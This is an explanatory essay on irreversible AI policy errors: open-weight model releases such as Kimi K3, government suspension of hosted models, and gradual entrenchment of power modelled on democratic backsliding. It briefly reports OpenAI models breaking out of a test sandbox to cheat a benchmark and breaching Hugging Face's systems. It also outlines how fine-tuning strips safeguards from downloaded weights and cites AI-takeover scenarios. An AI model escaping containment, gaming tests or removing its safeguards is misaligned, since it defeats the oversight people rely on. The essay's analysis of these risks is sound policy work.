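# Model Releases and Gradual Entrenchment as Points of No Return

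## Two errors that may be impossible to undo

In AI policy, a point of no return is the time after which the people who would correct an error can no longer do so, whether or not anyone can see the harm yet. Most errors can be corrected, as when a legislature amends a bad rule or a company patches a faulty product. Two errors may be impossible to undo: releasing a dangerous AI model so widely that nobody can recall it, and letting power over AI, and through AI over much else, become so concentrated that nobody can take it back. The obvious precaution against the first error is to keep powerful models with a few companies or governments, which is a step towards the second. The American AI industry quarrelled publicly over this tradeoff in July 2026.

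### The dispute of July 2026

On 24 July a coalition of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), prompted by a Chinese model. A week earlier the startup Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3 and declared it a rival to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) that policymakers in Washington were raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Kimi K3 has open weights, which means its developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the model does with an input) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes things like the code and the training data. By early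 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including Google and OpenAI, though both offer mostly closed models.

The signatories based their case partly on cost and access and partly on power. They wrote that concentrating advanced AI "behind a small number of closed models" creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They did not accept that closed models are safe by default, since such models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They asked Washington to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Much of the later commentary passed over their concession that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions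 are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July with a post denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

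Amodei's main fear was that authoritarian governments, especially the Chinese Communist Party, might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or very deep repression of their own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights; the most dangerous might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Open weights were part of a second worry, about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems (models that do not reliably act as people intend). Amodei thought open models could be riskier than closed ones in these areas, because guardrails are hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and weights "cannot be withdrawn" after release.

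So Anthropic instead asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to act against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and to require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories defended distillation as an ordinary technique but agreed that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying. The two sides disagreed most sharply over who gains from wide access. The signatories held that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thought wide access at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years.

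Both sides had money at stake. The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Nvidia, which led the campaign for the letter, sells more chips when there are more models, as Axios pointed out in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't settle whether either side is right.

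In the same month, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, and they breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but these refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. Axios presented the break-out as a live test of Amodei's argument that open weights are hard to control. The incident seems to support the signatories more, since published weights played no part in the reported break-out and open models helped the defenders.

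### What each side feared

A hosted model, the alternative to open weights, stays on its provider's computers, and people use it through a service that the provider can change or switch off. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after launch: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things for a copy that someone has downloaded.

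Governments can shut off access to a closed model, as the United States showed in the summer of 2026. The White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the resulting export controls forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). No government could have done that to a model with open weights. But the episode also supports the signatories' complaint, because whoever has the power to stop a dangerous model can also stop a useful one that other people depend on.

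Proliferation is the spread of a capability to many actors, whether by release, leak, theft, copying or independent development. Of these routes, publishing a model's weights has the clearest date. Concentration of power is a shift of economic, political or military control to a small group. Much concentration is ordinary and temporary, since a firm with most of a market can lose it to a better product or a lawsuit. Entrenchment is concentration that also weakens others' ability to reverse it, as when a dominant firm chooses its regulator or a ruling party chooses the judges who hear complaints against it.

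The two sides in July were worried about different stages of this process. The signatories were worried, roughly, about customers locked into one of three AI providers. That is concentration, which competitors or antitrust courts might still undo. Amodei was worried about a state with permanent military superiority, which would already be entrenched. Neither side denied the other's danger outright. Microsoft and its co-signatories granted that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and Anthropic agreed that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, also see less dependence on a few providers as a benefit of openness.

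### What "impossible" means

"Impossible to undo" can mean two easily confused things. An outcome is irreversible in principle if nothing anyone could do would restore what was lost. Human extinction is a clear example. Other outcomes are reversible in principle, but reversing them would take more resources than anyone will commit or more time than anyone has.

Strictly speaking, a release of weights falls under the second description. It could in principle be undone by finding and deleting every copy, but nobody knows where all the copies are, and anyone who has one can make another in minutes. The signatories' "difficult to trace or reverse" is therefore more exact than Amodei's "cannot be withdrawn", though Amodei's wording is more practical. Knowledge that people have already extracted from the model comes closer to being irreversible in principle, because they would still remember it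 after the files were deleted.

Entrenchment is also reversible in principle, because people can repeal laws and break up companies, but they gradually lose the ability to do so, and sometimes the wish to. Alfour, who writes on the politics of AI, distinguishes a "hard" point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off, from a "soft" one, when people no longer want to because the economy, the military or their own relationships have come to depend on the systems. Alfour thinks the soft one will probably come first and be roughly as hard to recover from. A reader objected that political will fluctuates, so its absence this year doesn't show that a point of no return has passed, since it may return next year. Alfour answered that institutions can become so captive that no independent will to govern remains. That answer works only where the captivity maintains itself,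 which is what distinguishes entrenchment from a temporary loss of political will.

### The date that matters

If an error can become permanent before its harm appears, the date that matters for planning is when it becomes permanent. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made this argument for an extreme case, in which AI systems themselves seize control. People were asking when that might happen in order to judge whether a slow career plan, such as years of study, could help in time. Kokotajlo answered that the relevant date is when those trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which may be years before any AI is in control.

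The essay gives three illustrations. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. People wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously, even though AI can do little else yet. Only the first resembles a conventional emergency, since in the other two life goes on and no single event marks the loss. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly says that attention belongs on the time when people can still act rather than the time when the event happens.

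A commenter under the essay objected that influence over AI is lost continuously rather than on a single day, and that a point of no return exists only relative to somebody's plan. Some influence, the commenter added, was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. If somebody drops a one-kilogram ball, its momentum after $t$ seconds is $9.8t$ kilogram-metres per second. If the only way to stop it is a net that can hold up to 19.6, the point of no return comes at two seconds; with a net twice as strong, it comes at four. The point of no return therefore can't be used to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the net's strength.

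Kokotajlo's essay contains a partial answer. It defines the date relative to a "we", a particular group with a particular amount of influence, and it allows that control may slip away over years and may already be doing so. The commenter complained that this comes as an afterthought when it should be the starting point, and that seems right. A single date is an approximation, and it means something only if you say who is acting and with what tools. The approximation is accurate almost to the minute for a developer about to publish weights, but it may be off by years for a country whose courts are losing their independence one appointment at a time. Two well-informed people could place that country's date in different decades.

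### Noticing, responding and running out of time

With an actor and a tool fixed, the requirement for stopping an error is simple arithmetic. Start a clock when the error begins. Let $N$ be the time until someone notices, $R$ the time they then need to respond, and $P$ the time until the point of no return. The error can be stopped only if

$$N + R < P.$$

Put differently, the response window, $P - N$, has to be longer than $R$. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient, since people who notice in time may still disagree or give up. All three quantities can change. A stronger net raises $P$. So would slower development, which is one way to read a third letter from that July. In it, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies by Willison's count, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated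 AI development. Acting on thinner evidence lowers $N$ but causes more false alarms. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave society exposed.

In a hypothetical case, a company decides on 1 March to publish a model's weights on 31 March, so $P$ is 30 days. On 21 March an outside tester finds that the model will coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The board needs five days to check the finding and cancel. Twenty days plus five is less than 30, so the company can stop the release in time. Had the tester finished on 29 March, the sum would have been 33, and the company would have published before its board decided. Had the finding come in April, no value of $R$ would have been small enough, because taking down the download page would not delete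 the copies other people already had. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what a developer does before release. It also gives a measure of how much capability a single release can make public. In August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological risk.

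The second invented case is slower. A finance ministry hires one company's AI system to choose which tax returns to audit. Ten months later the system is also drafting the ministry's contracts. After twenty months it ranks the complaints that reach the national audit office, which dismisses half its investigators to save money. After thirty months, a new law lets the minister appoint the head of that office. The point of no return comes in month 48, when the minister's appointees gain a majority on the court that could have struck all this down. Political scientists would call this democratic backsliding, the piecemeal weakening of democracy by an elected government. Suppose that unwinding the changes always takes half as long as they have been running, because each new step depends on the earlier ones. Then $R = N/2$, the condition becomes $1.5N < 48$, and somebody has to notice before month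 32. If a reporter connects the steps in month 12, the repair is complete by month 18. Month 36 is too late because the repair would run to month 54, even though the court will still be independent for another year. The ministry announced every step, and parliament could have reversed any one of them within weeks of its taking effect.

The two cases fail on different terms of the inequality. Everyone can see and date the release, but once it has happened there is almost no time left to respond. In the ministry's case the response window was four years long, but it took most of that time to notice the entrenchment. The hypothesis is that courts, regulators and the press are likely to see a dangerous release too late to correct it, and to miss a gradual entrenchment while there is still time to correct it.

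The invented cases are not evidence for this claim, because their numbers were chosen to fit it. It would count against the claim if thieves could take weights quietly, so that proliferation had no visible date, or if a small group could use AI to seize power overnight. It would also count against it if institutions usually notice slow concentration of power early but fail to act, because more monitoring would then help very little.

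## How publishing a model becomes irreversible

Publishing a model has roughly seven stages. The developer trains it, decides to release it, announces the release and uploads the weights. Then other people copy the files, alter them and use them. Until the upload, the developer can cancel the release with one decision. A few hours after the upload, nobody can, although some companies and governments can still make the copies harder to use.

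### From training to use

Training happens in private. Outsiders rarely know what a model can do at this stage, and the developer may not know either. A foreign government can interfere mainly through the hardware, and only in advance. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

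The decision to publish is just as private, unless the developer has invited outside testers or a government to examine the model first. Stopping is easiest at this stage, because no customers are waiting for the model. The announcement then makes the decision public. Cancelling after that is embarrassing, but the developer can still do it, and a government with authority over the developer can order it.

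The developer uploads the files to a third party, usually Hugging Face, which could refuse them, though the developer could then use another site. People start copying the files at once. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the weights of Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes, which take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. In practice, the point of no return comes when the first complete copy reaches somebody who would not delete it on request. The site can count downloads, but nobody can count the further copies made from them, and the developer learns of an altered version only if whoever made it publishes it. Use is the hardest stage to observe. People can run a model on their own machines without anyone's permission, but those who rent machines depend on a cloud company that could refuse them.

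After uploading a model, a developer can still take down the download page, stop fixing bugs, and offer later versions on stricter terms. It can also enforce the licence, but only against people it can find. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the Kimi K3 licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large commercial products to display its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use. These terms give Moonshot some hold over an identifiable cloud company but almost none over a criminal. Even an explicit ban may have little effect. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

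The safeguards don't reliably survive copying either. Providers of hosted models generally train the model to refuse dangerous requests and also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Classifiers are separate programs, so someone with a downloaded model can run it without them. The refusals are in the weights, but more training can remove them. The owner of a copy collects examples of a model answering requests it would normally refuse, then adjusts the copy's parameters until it answers them too. This fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training because the model already has the underlying knowledge.

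Özcan and colleagues say that removing a model's safeguards takes minimal cost and effort. They add that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often don't detect the change. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reports that researchers have shown that an attacker who has the weights can always find some jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) that defeats trained-in refusals. Safeguards on an open model may still be worth including because, as Commey notes, they can deter casual misusers even if a skilled attacker removes them.

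### How much warning five releases gave

Outsiders usually learn of a release from its announcement, so their response window is the time between the announcement and the upload. That time has varied enormously. The intervals below come from Commey, and the last column applies the timing condition $N + R < P$ to an institution that starts responding on the day of the announcement.

| Model | Developer | From announcement to weights | The institution can stop it only if |
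|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | OpenAI, 2019 | 264 days | $R$ is under 264 days |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | Same day | It acted before the announcement |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Same day | It acted before the announcement |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, August 2025 | Same day | It acted before the announcement |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, July 2026 | 11 days | $R$ is under 11 days |

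OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 first and held back the largest while it watched for misuse. An agency that needed six months to study the model and reach a decision would have had time to spare, if OpenAI had been willing to listen or the agency had been able to compel it. With the three same-day releases, an agency that relied on the announcement had no time to act, however fast it worked. Anyone who knew earlier had more time. OpenAI's own testers had gpt-oss before the public did, so the company had a chance to stop the release that outsiders did not have.

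Commey chose the five cases because they followed different paths, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of release is. The table also overstates how much time outsiders have, because nobody can tell from an announcement whether a model is dangerous. Somebody has to test it, which takes up part of the window.

### The eleven days of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced its model on 16 July 2026. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the company offered hosted access immediately and promised the full weights by 27 July. Hugging Face's countdown page, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed to the minute when the weights would go public and the release would become irreversible. People could sign up for an email when that happened, and 230 were waiting with less than two days left.

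David Sacks called the model's performance "concerning" on 17 July. Three days later, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the launch had revived several ideas for restricting Chinese models that officials had considered and dropped the year before. The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies could publish a warning. The White House could make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Commerce could also use its powers over domestic supply chains.

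The argument soon turned to theft. Caixin Global's *Moonshot open sources Kimi K3 as US China AI tensions intensify* (2026) reports that presidential adviser Michael Kratsios alleged on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the next day. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The administration was not asking Moonshot to keep the weights private on safety grounds. Kratsios defended open models while making the accusation, according to Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

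Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, on schedule, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported the release the next day. None of the options in Washington could have prevented it, because they would only have restricted Americans who might use or host the model, or punished Moonshot later. American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release, as *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) observed. They might have pressured Hugging Face, an American company, but Moonshot also used ModelScope, a Chinese site. Only Moonshot and the Chinese government could have stopped the release, and Commey describes that government as regulating public AI services at home while promoting open-source AI abroad.

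The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did test Kimi K3 in time, and on 23 July they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working attack. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. It never ran its own code on a target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards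 did not prevent it from attempting these attacks.

These results don't make the release look like a catastrophic error, though they cover only cyberattacks and show that the model could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself once inside. The timing is more troubling, because the results came out on the seventh day and an institution waiting for evidence would have had four days to act. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the two institutes could run. UK AISI planned to wait until the weights were public before testing Kimi K3 on the same basis as earlier open models. A worse result at that stage could have helped people prepare, but it would have come too late to stop the release.

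People who downloaded the files could not necessarily use them. Moonshot recommended running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations, and Commey concludes that for people without such equipment "downloadable" and "usable" remain far apart. This leaves some control with chip sellers and cloud companies after the developer has lost its own. The barrier isn't very secure, though, because the recommendation is for running the model efficiently and isn't a minimum. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Dell's website already lists a Dell server as a compatible platform. Other releases have needed much less hardware. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1. Hardware requirements give people time to patch software or catch criminals, but the files will still be available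 when the hardware gets cheaper.

### A model that the government could switch off

About six weeks before the Kimi K3 upload, the Commerce Department had stopped an American model within hours. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. According to the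 Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic disputed that this was serious in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

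Counting from the launch, $N$ was about three days and $R$ a few hours. The weights had not been published, so $P$ was a long way off. The government could act on thin evidence because it could also reverse its decision, and when Fable came back, the new safeguard applied to every user. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the new classifier would have protected only against people who chose to install it.

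Even so, the pause had lasting consequences. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the power to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Kahn argues that customers had learned not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential, and that many were now considering open models, the best of which were Chinese. Recalling a model may therefore push people towards open models, which nobody can recall. Suspending a hosted model also cannot take back what others have already learned from its answers. If Kratsios's accusation is right, some of Fable's abilities are now in Kimi K3's published weights.

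### Acting before the upload

Developers of open-weight models need to do their safety work before the upload. They can begin by testing what other people could turn the model into, since the model's refusals may hide abilities that an attacker could recover in an afternoon. In adversarial fine-tuning, testers train a copy of the model as a malicious user might, then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before publishing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that on one test of biological know-how, the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities. The company still released the weights. Other leading open models had scored about as well, so the marginal risk (what the release added to what people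 could already do) was smaller than the score alone suggests.

This kind of testing brings $N$ forward, but only for dangers that the testers find. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The result also depends on the attacker the testers assume. Fine-tuning a copy for a day on a small budget may reveal little about what a state programme could do in a year. The taxonomy therefore proposes that developers state their assumptions about the attacker beforehand, including expertise, money, equipment and time.

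In a tiered release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and opens the weights last, if at all. Özcan and colleagues would make each step depend on credible evidence that the risks are manageable. One version gives defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, a head start in which to fix what the model finds. Commey works out when this would succeed. Suppose the defenders put their protection in place at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and the public release comes after $\tau$ years. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the defenders finish before either the attackers or the release with probability

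$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers when there is no deadline, and the part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the release. In Commey's illustrative baseline, $\mu$ is 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average, and $\lambda$ is 0.95, so attackers need about a year. At these rates, which are assumed and have not been measured, a head start of 11 days (the wait for Kimi K3's weights) would succeed about 7% of the time, and one of 264 days (the wait for GPT-2's) about 66%. A long wait can also be nearly useless if defenders are slow ($\mu = 0.5$) and attackers are fast ($\lambda = 4$). A full year would then give a probability of only 11%, and no extension could raise it above one in nine.

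Tests and tiers work only if the developer is willing to stop, so some people want the government to decide whether a model is released. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. A compulsory test would be stronger, but it might still not prevent a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework that requires CAISI to evaluate a model before release but gives it no power to block the model, and lets the developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. Dangerous models could then be released because CAISI lacked the staff to evaluate them in time.

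Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The difference matters most for open weights, because nobody can take them back once they are published. Under an approval rule, an unfinished evaluation delays the release, which the government can still approve later, whereas a rule that treats a missed deadline as permission lets the release go ahead. The drawback of requiring approval is that a slow or hostile regulator can also make users wait for harmless models, much as Fable's users had to in June.

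Emergency powers fall between these approaches. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary order developers to suspend or restrict models, including those used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Such an order would work against a hosted model at any time, but it would work against open weights only if the Secretary knew enough to issue it before the upload. Neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026.

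### Developers out of reach

Sacks objected to approval rules the day after the Kimi K3 announcement, writing that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down." An American licence requirement binds American developers, and a Chinese competitor can publish while they wait. On this view, the dangerous model is still released, but by another country's company, and the United States loses its lead.

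One reply is that a government can control its own market even when it can't control a foreign laboratory. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before companies can sell or offer it in the United States. This would remove the unfairness to American developers and give foreign ones a commercial reason to test. But it wouldn't keep the weights from anyone prepared to break the law. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, judged that downloadable weights could make even an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

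Chip controls are a second way to influence foreign releases, since a government that cannot stop an upload may still affect who can train or run a very large model. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips. But the investigation could affect only future models, and chip controls do little about models small enough to run on a single machine.

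The reply I find most persuasive would be that the gate needs to cover only the most capable models.

In July 2026 the models with the most dangerous abilities were American, and Kimi K3 trailed them by a wide margin in the official cyber tests. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore have covered those models and kept their abilities out of public circulation until a foreign laboratory caught up. Commey cites British estimates that leading open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. That delay is worth little unless defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. The argument also fails if the most capable model belongs to a developer the rule doesn't cover.

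Sacks's objection is therefore right about Kimi K3 but too broad as an argument against all approval rules. Only an agreement that included China would close the gap completely. In its 2023 Senate testimony, OpenAI supported licensing or registration for the most capable models but warned that such rules would need international coordination to work. Sam Altman's more recent proposal would start with the G7, which does not include China. Advance notice helps only institutions that can act before the weights are out, so without an agreement that included China, a longer countdown on Hugging Face would have given American officials more time to argue but no more power to stop the upload.

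## How reversible steps add up to lasting control

Entrenchment can become permanent without a single act like uploading a model. A parliament might pass ten laws, each of which it could repeal a week later, but be unable to repeal all ten after five years, because by then its members have won their seats under new rules and new judges review its decisions. Political scientists have studied this mostly in elected governments, so their theory and evidence apply to companies and AI only by analogy.

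### Why ten steps are harder to undo than one

Later steps can weaken the means of reversing earlier ones. In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman compared sixteen countries where elected leaders weakened democracy between 1998 and 2019. They argue that democracy rests on fair elections, political rights such as free speech, and checks by courts, legislatures and independent agencies, and that each of these supports depends on the others. Courts protect the right to campaign, campaigning gives voters a real choice, and voters can remove a government that attacks the courts. A leader who has weakened one of these supports meets less resistance when attacking the next.

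Rules that are harmless separately can also do harm together. In 2004, Venezuela under President Hugo Chávez banned media content that "foments citizens' anxiety". A vague law like that does limited damage while independent judges read it narrowly. Soon after Chávez survived a recall vote that year, the governing majority enlarged the Supreme Court from twenty members to thirty-two and filled the vacancies with loyalists. Enlarging a court isn't necessarily undemocratic either, so a reviewer who looked at one law at a time might have approved both. Together, however, they left broadcasters with a vague prohibition and no neutral court to appeal to, and the government later withdrew the licence of the largest independent channel.

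Reversing many changes is also harder than reversing one. Suppose a new government has a 90% chance of getting any one repeal through, and that the outcomes are independent. Its chance of getting all ten through is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If each repeal takes three months of parliamentary time, ten take two and a half years, which is most of a four-year term. For this reason, repairs in the invented finance ministry case are assumed to take longer the longer the changes have been running. Reversal would be easier than these figures suggest if a landslide winner repealed everything in one bill, and harder if people who owe their jobs to the new rules organised to keep them.

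Refusing a further step also achieves less as the steps accumulate. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, a survey in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, describe a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton in which a president repeatedly asks for more authority. Another institution, such as the legislature, can refuse, but it sometimes agrees because it might want a stronger president in some future emergency. If it later refuses a request, the president keeps the authority already gained. For example, if the legislature grants one unit of authority to a president who had none and then refuses a request for more, the president still has one unit, whereas refusing the first request would have left the president with none.

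### Ten steps towards an election nobody can win

The following numbers are purely an illustration. An opposition party expects 53% of the vote at the next election and needs 50% to win. The forecast is uncertain, and the possible results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each step the government takes, such as redrawing districts in its own favour, raises the share that the opposition needs by one point. After $k$ steps the opposition wins with probability

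$$\Phi\left(\frac{53-(50+k)}{4}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{3-k}{4}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Steps taken | Share needed | Chance of winning | Points lost with the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 77% | – |
| 1 | 51% | 69% | 8 |
| 2 | 52% | 60% | 9 |
| 3 | 53% | 50% | 10 |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 10 |
| 5 | 55% | 31% | 9 |
| 6 | 56% | 23% | 8 |
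| 7 | 57% | 16% | 7 |
| 8 | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| 9 | 59% | 7% | 4 |
| 10 | 60% | 4% | 3 |

The opposition never loses more than ten percentage points in a single step, so it can never identify any one step as decisive. The last steps look the least important because the opposition has so little left to lose. It loses less in the ninth and tenth steps combined than in the first.

Undoing a step also helps less as more steps accumulate. If a court strikes down one step after three have been taken, the opposition's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points, but the same ruling after ten steps raises it by only three. To get back to an even chance after ten steps, the opposition would need seven of them undone. Winning more voters helps more, but after enough steps it also falls short. A scandal that moved the opposition's expected vote from 53% to 57% would give it a 69% chance of winning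 after five steps, but only 23% after ten.

When the opposition passed its point of no return depends on how low its chances must fall before we count it as lost. If the cutoff is an even chance, it passed that point at the fourth step. With a cutoff of one in three it was the fifth, with one in ten the ninth, and with one in twenty the tenth. If the government takes one step a year, people who agree on every number in the table can disagree by six years about the date. Real cases have the same problem. Haggard and Kaufman, in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*, ask whether Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey was already an autocrat at the end of his first term in 2007, at the end of his second in 2011, or only on becoming president in 2014. They add that oppositions find it hard to rally without knowing when the line was crossed.

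The table also covers only the next election. Suppose the government stops after five steps, and the opposition has a 31% chance of winning each later election. If the results are independent, the opposition has about a 67% chance of winning at least one of the next three, so it still has a good chance if somebody can prevent a sixth step. With ten steps in place, its chance of winning at least one of three is only about 12%.

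### A model in which voters see every step

The voters in that illustration don't react to anything the government does. Real voters might, so it is puzzling that they often fail to stop a process that will hurt them. Luo and Przeworski (2023) built a model in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* to explain this without assuming that anyone is fooled.

The model by Grillo and colleagues has an incumbent who wants to be impossible to remove, an electorate that acts as a single voter, and a new challenger each period. Each has a position on a line, with the electorate at 0 and the incumbent between 0 and 1. With probability $\gamma$ the challenger shares the voters' position at 0. Otherwise the challenger is an extremist at −1, further from the voters than the incumbent is. The voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a poor incumbent with a better politician when one comes along.

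In each period the incumbent decides whether to take a step against democracy. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the incumbent stays in office after the voters have withdrawn their support. It starts at zero, and changes according to

$$\phi_t=(1-\rho_t)\,\phi_{t-1}+\rho_t\,\psi,$$

where $\rho_t$ is 1 if the incumbent takes a step and 0 if not, and $\psi$ is a random number between $\phi_{t-1}$ and 1. In words, without a step $\phi$ stays where it was, and with one it moves up by an amount nobody knows in advance. It never comes down. Three steps might take it from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.35 and then to 0.7, at which point voters who want the incumbent out will succeed only 30% of the time.

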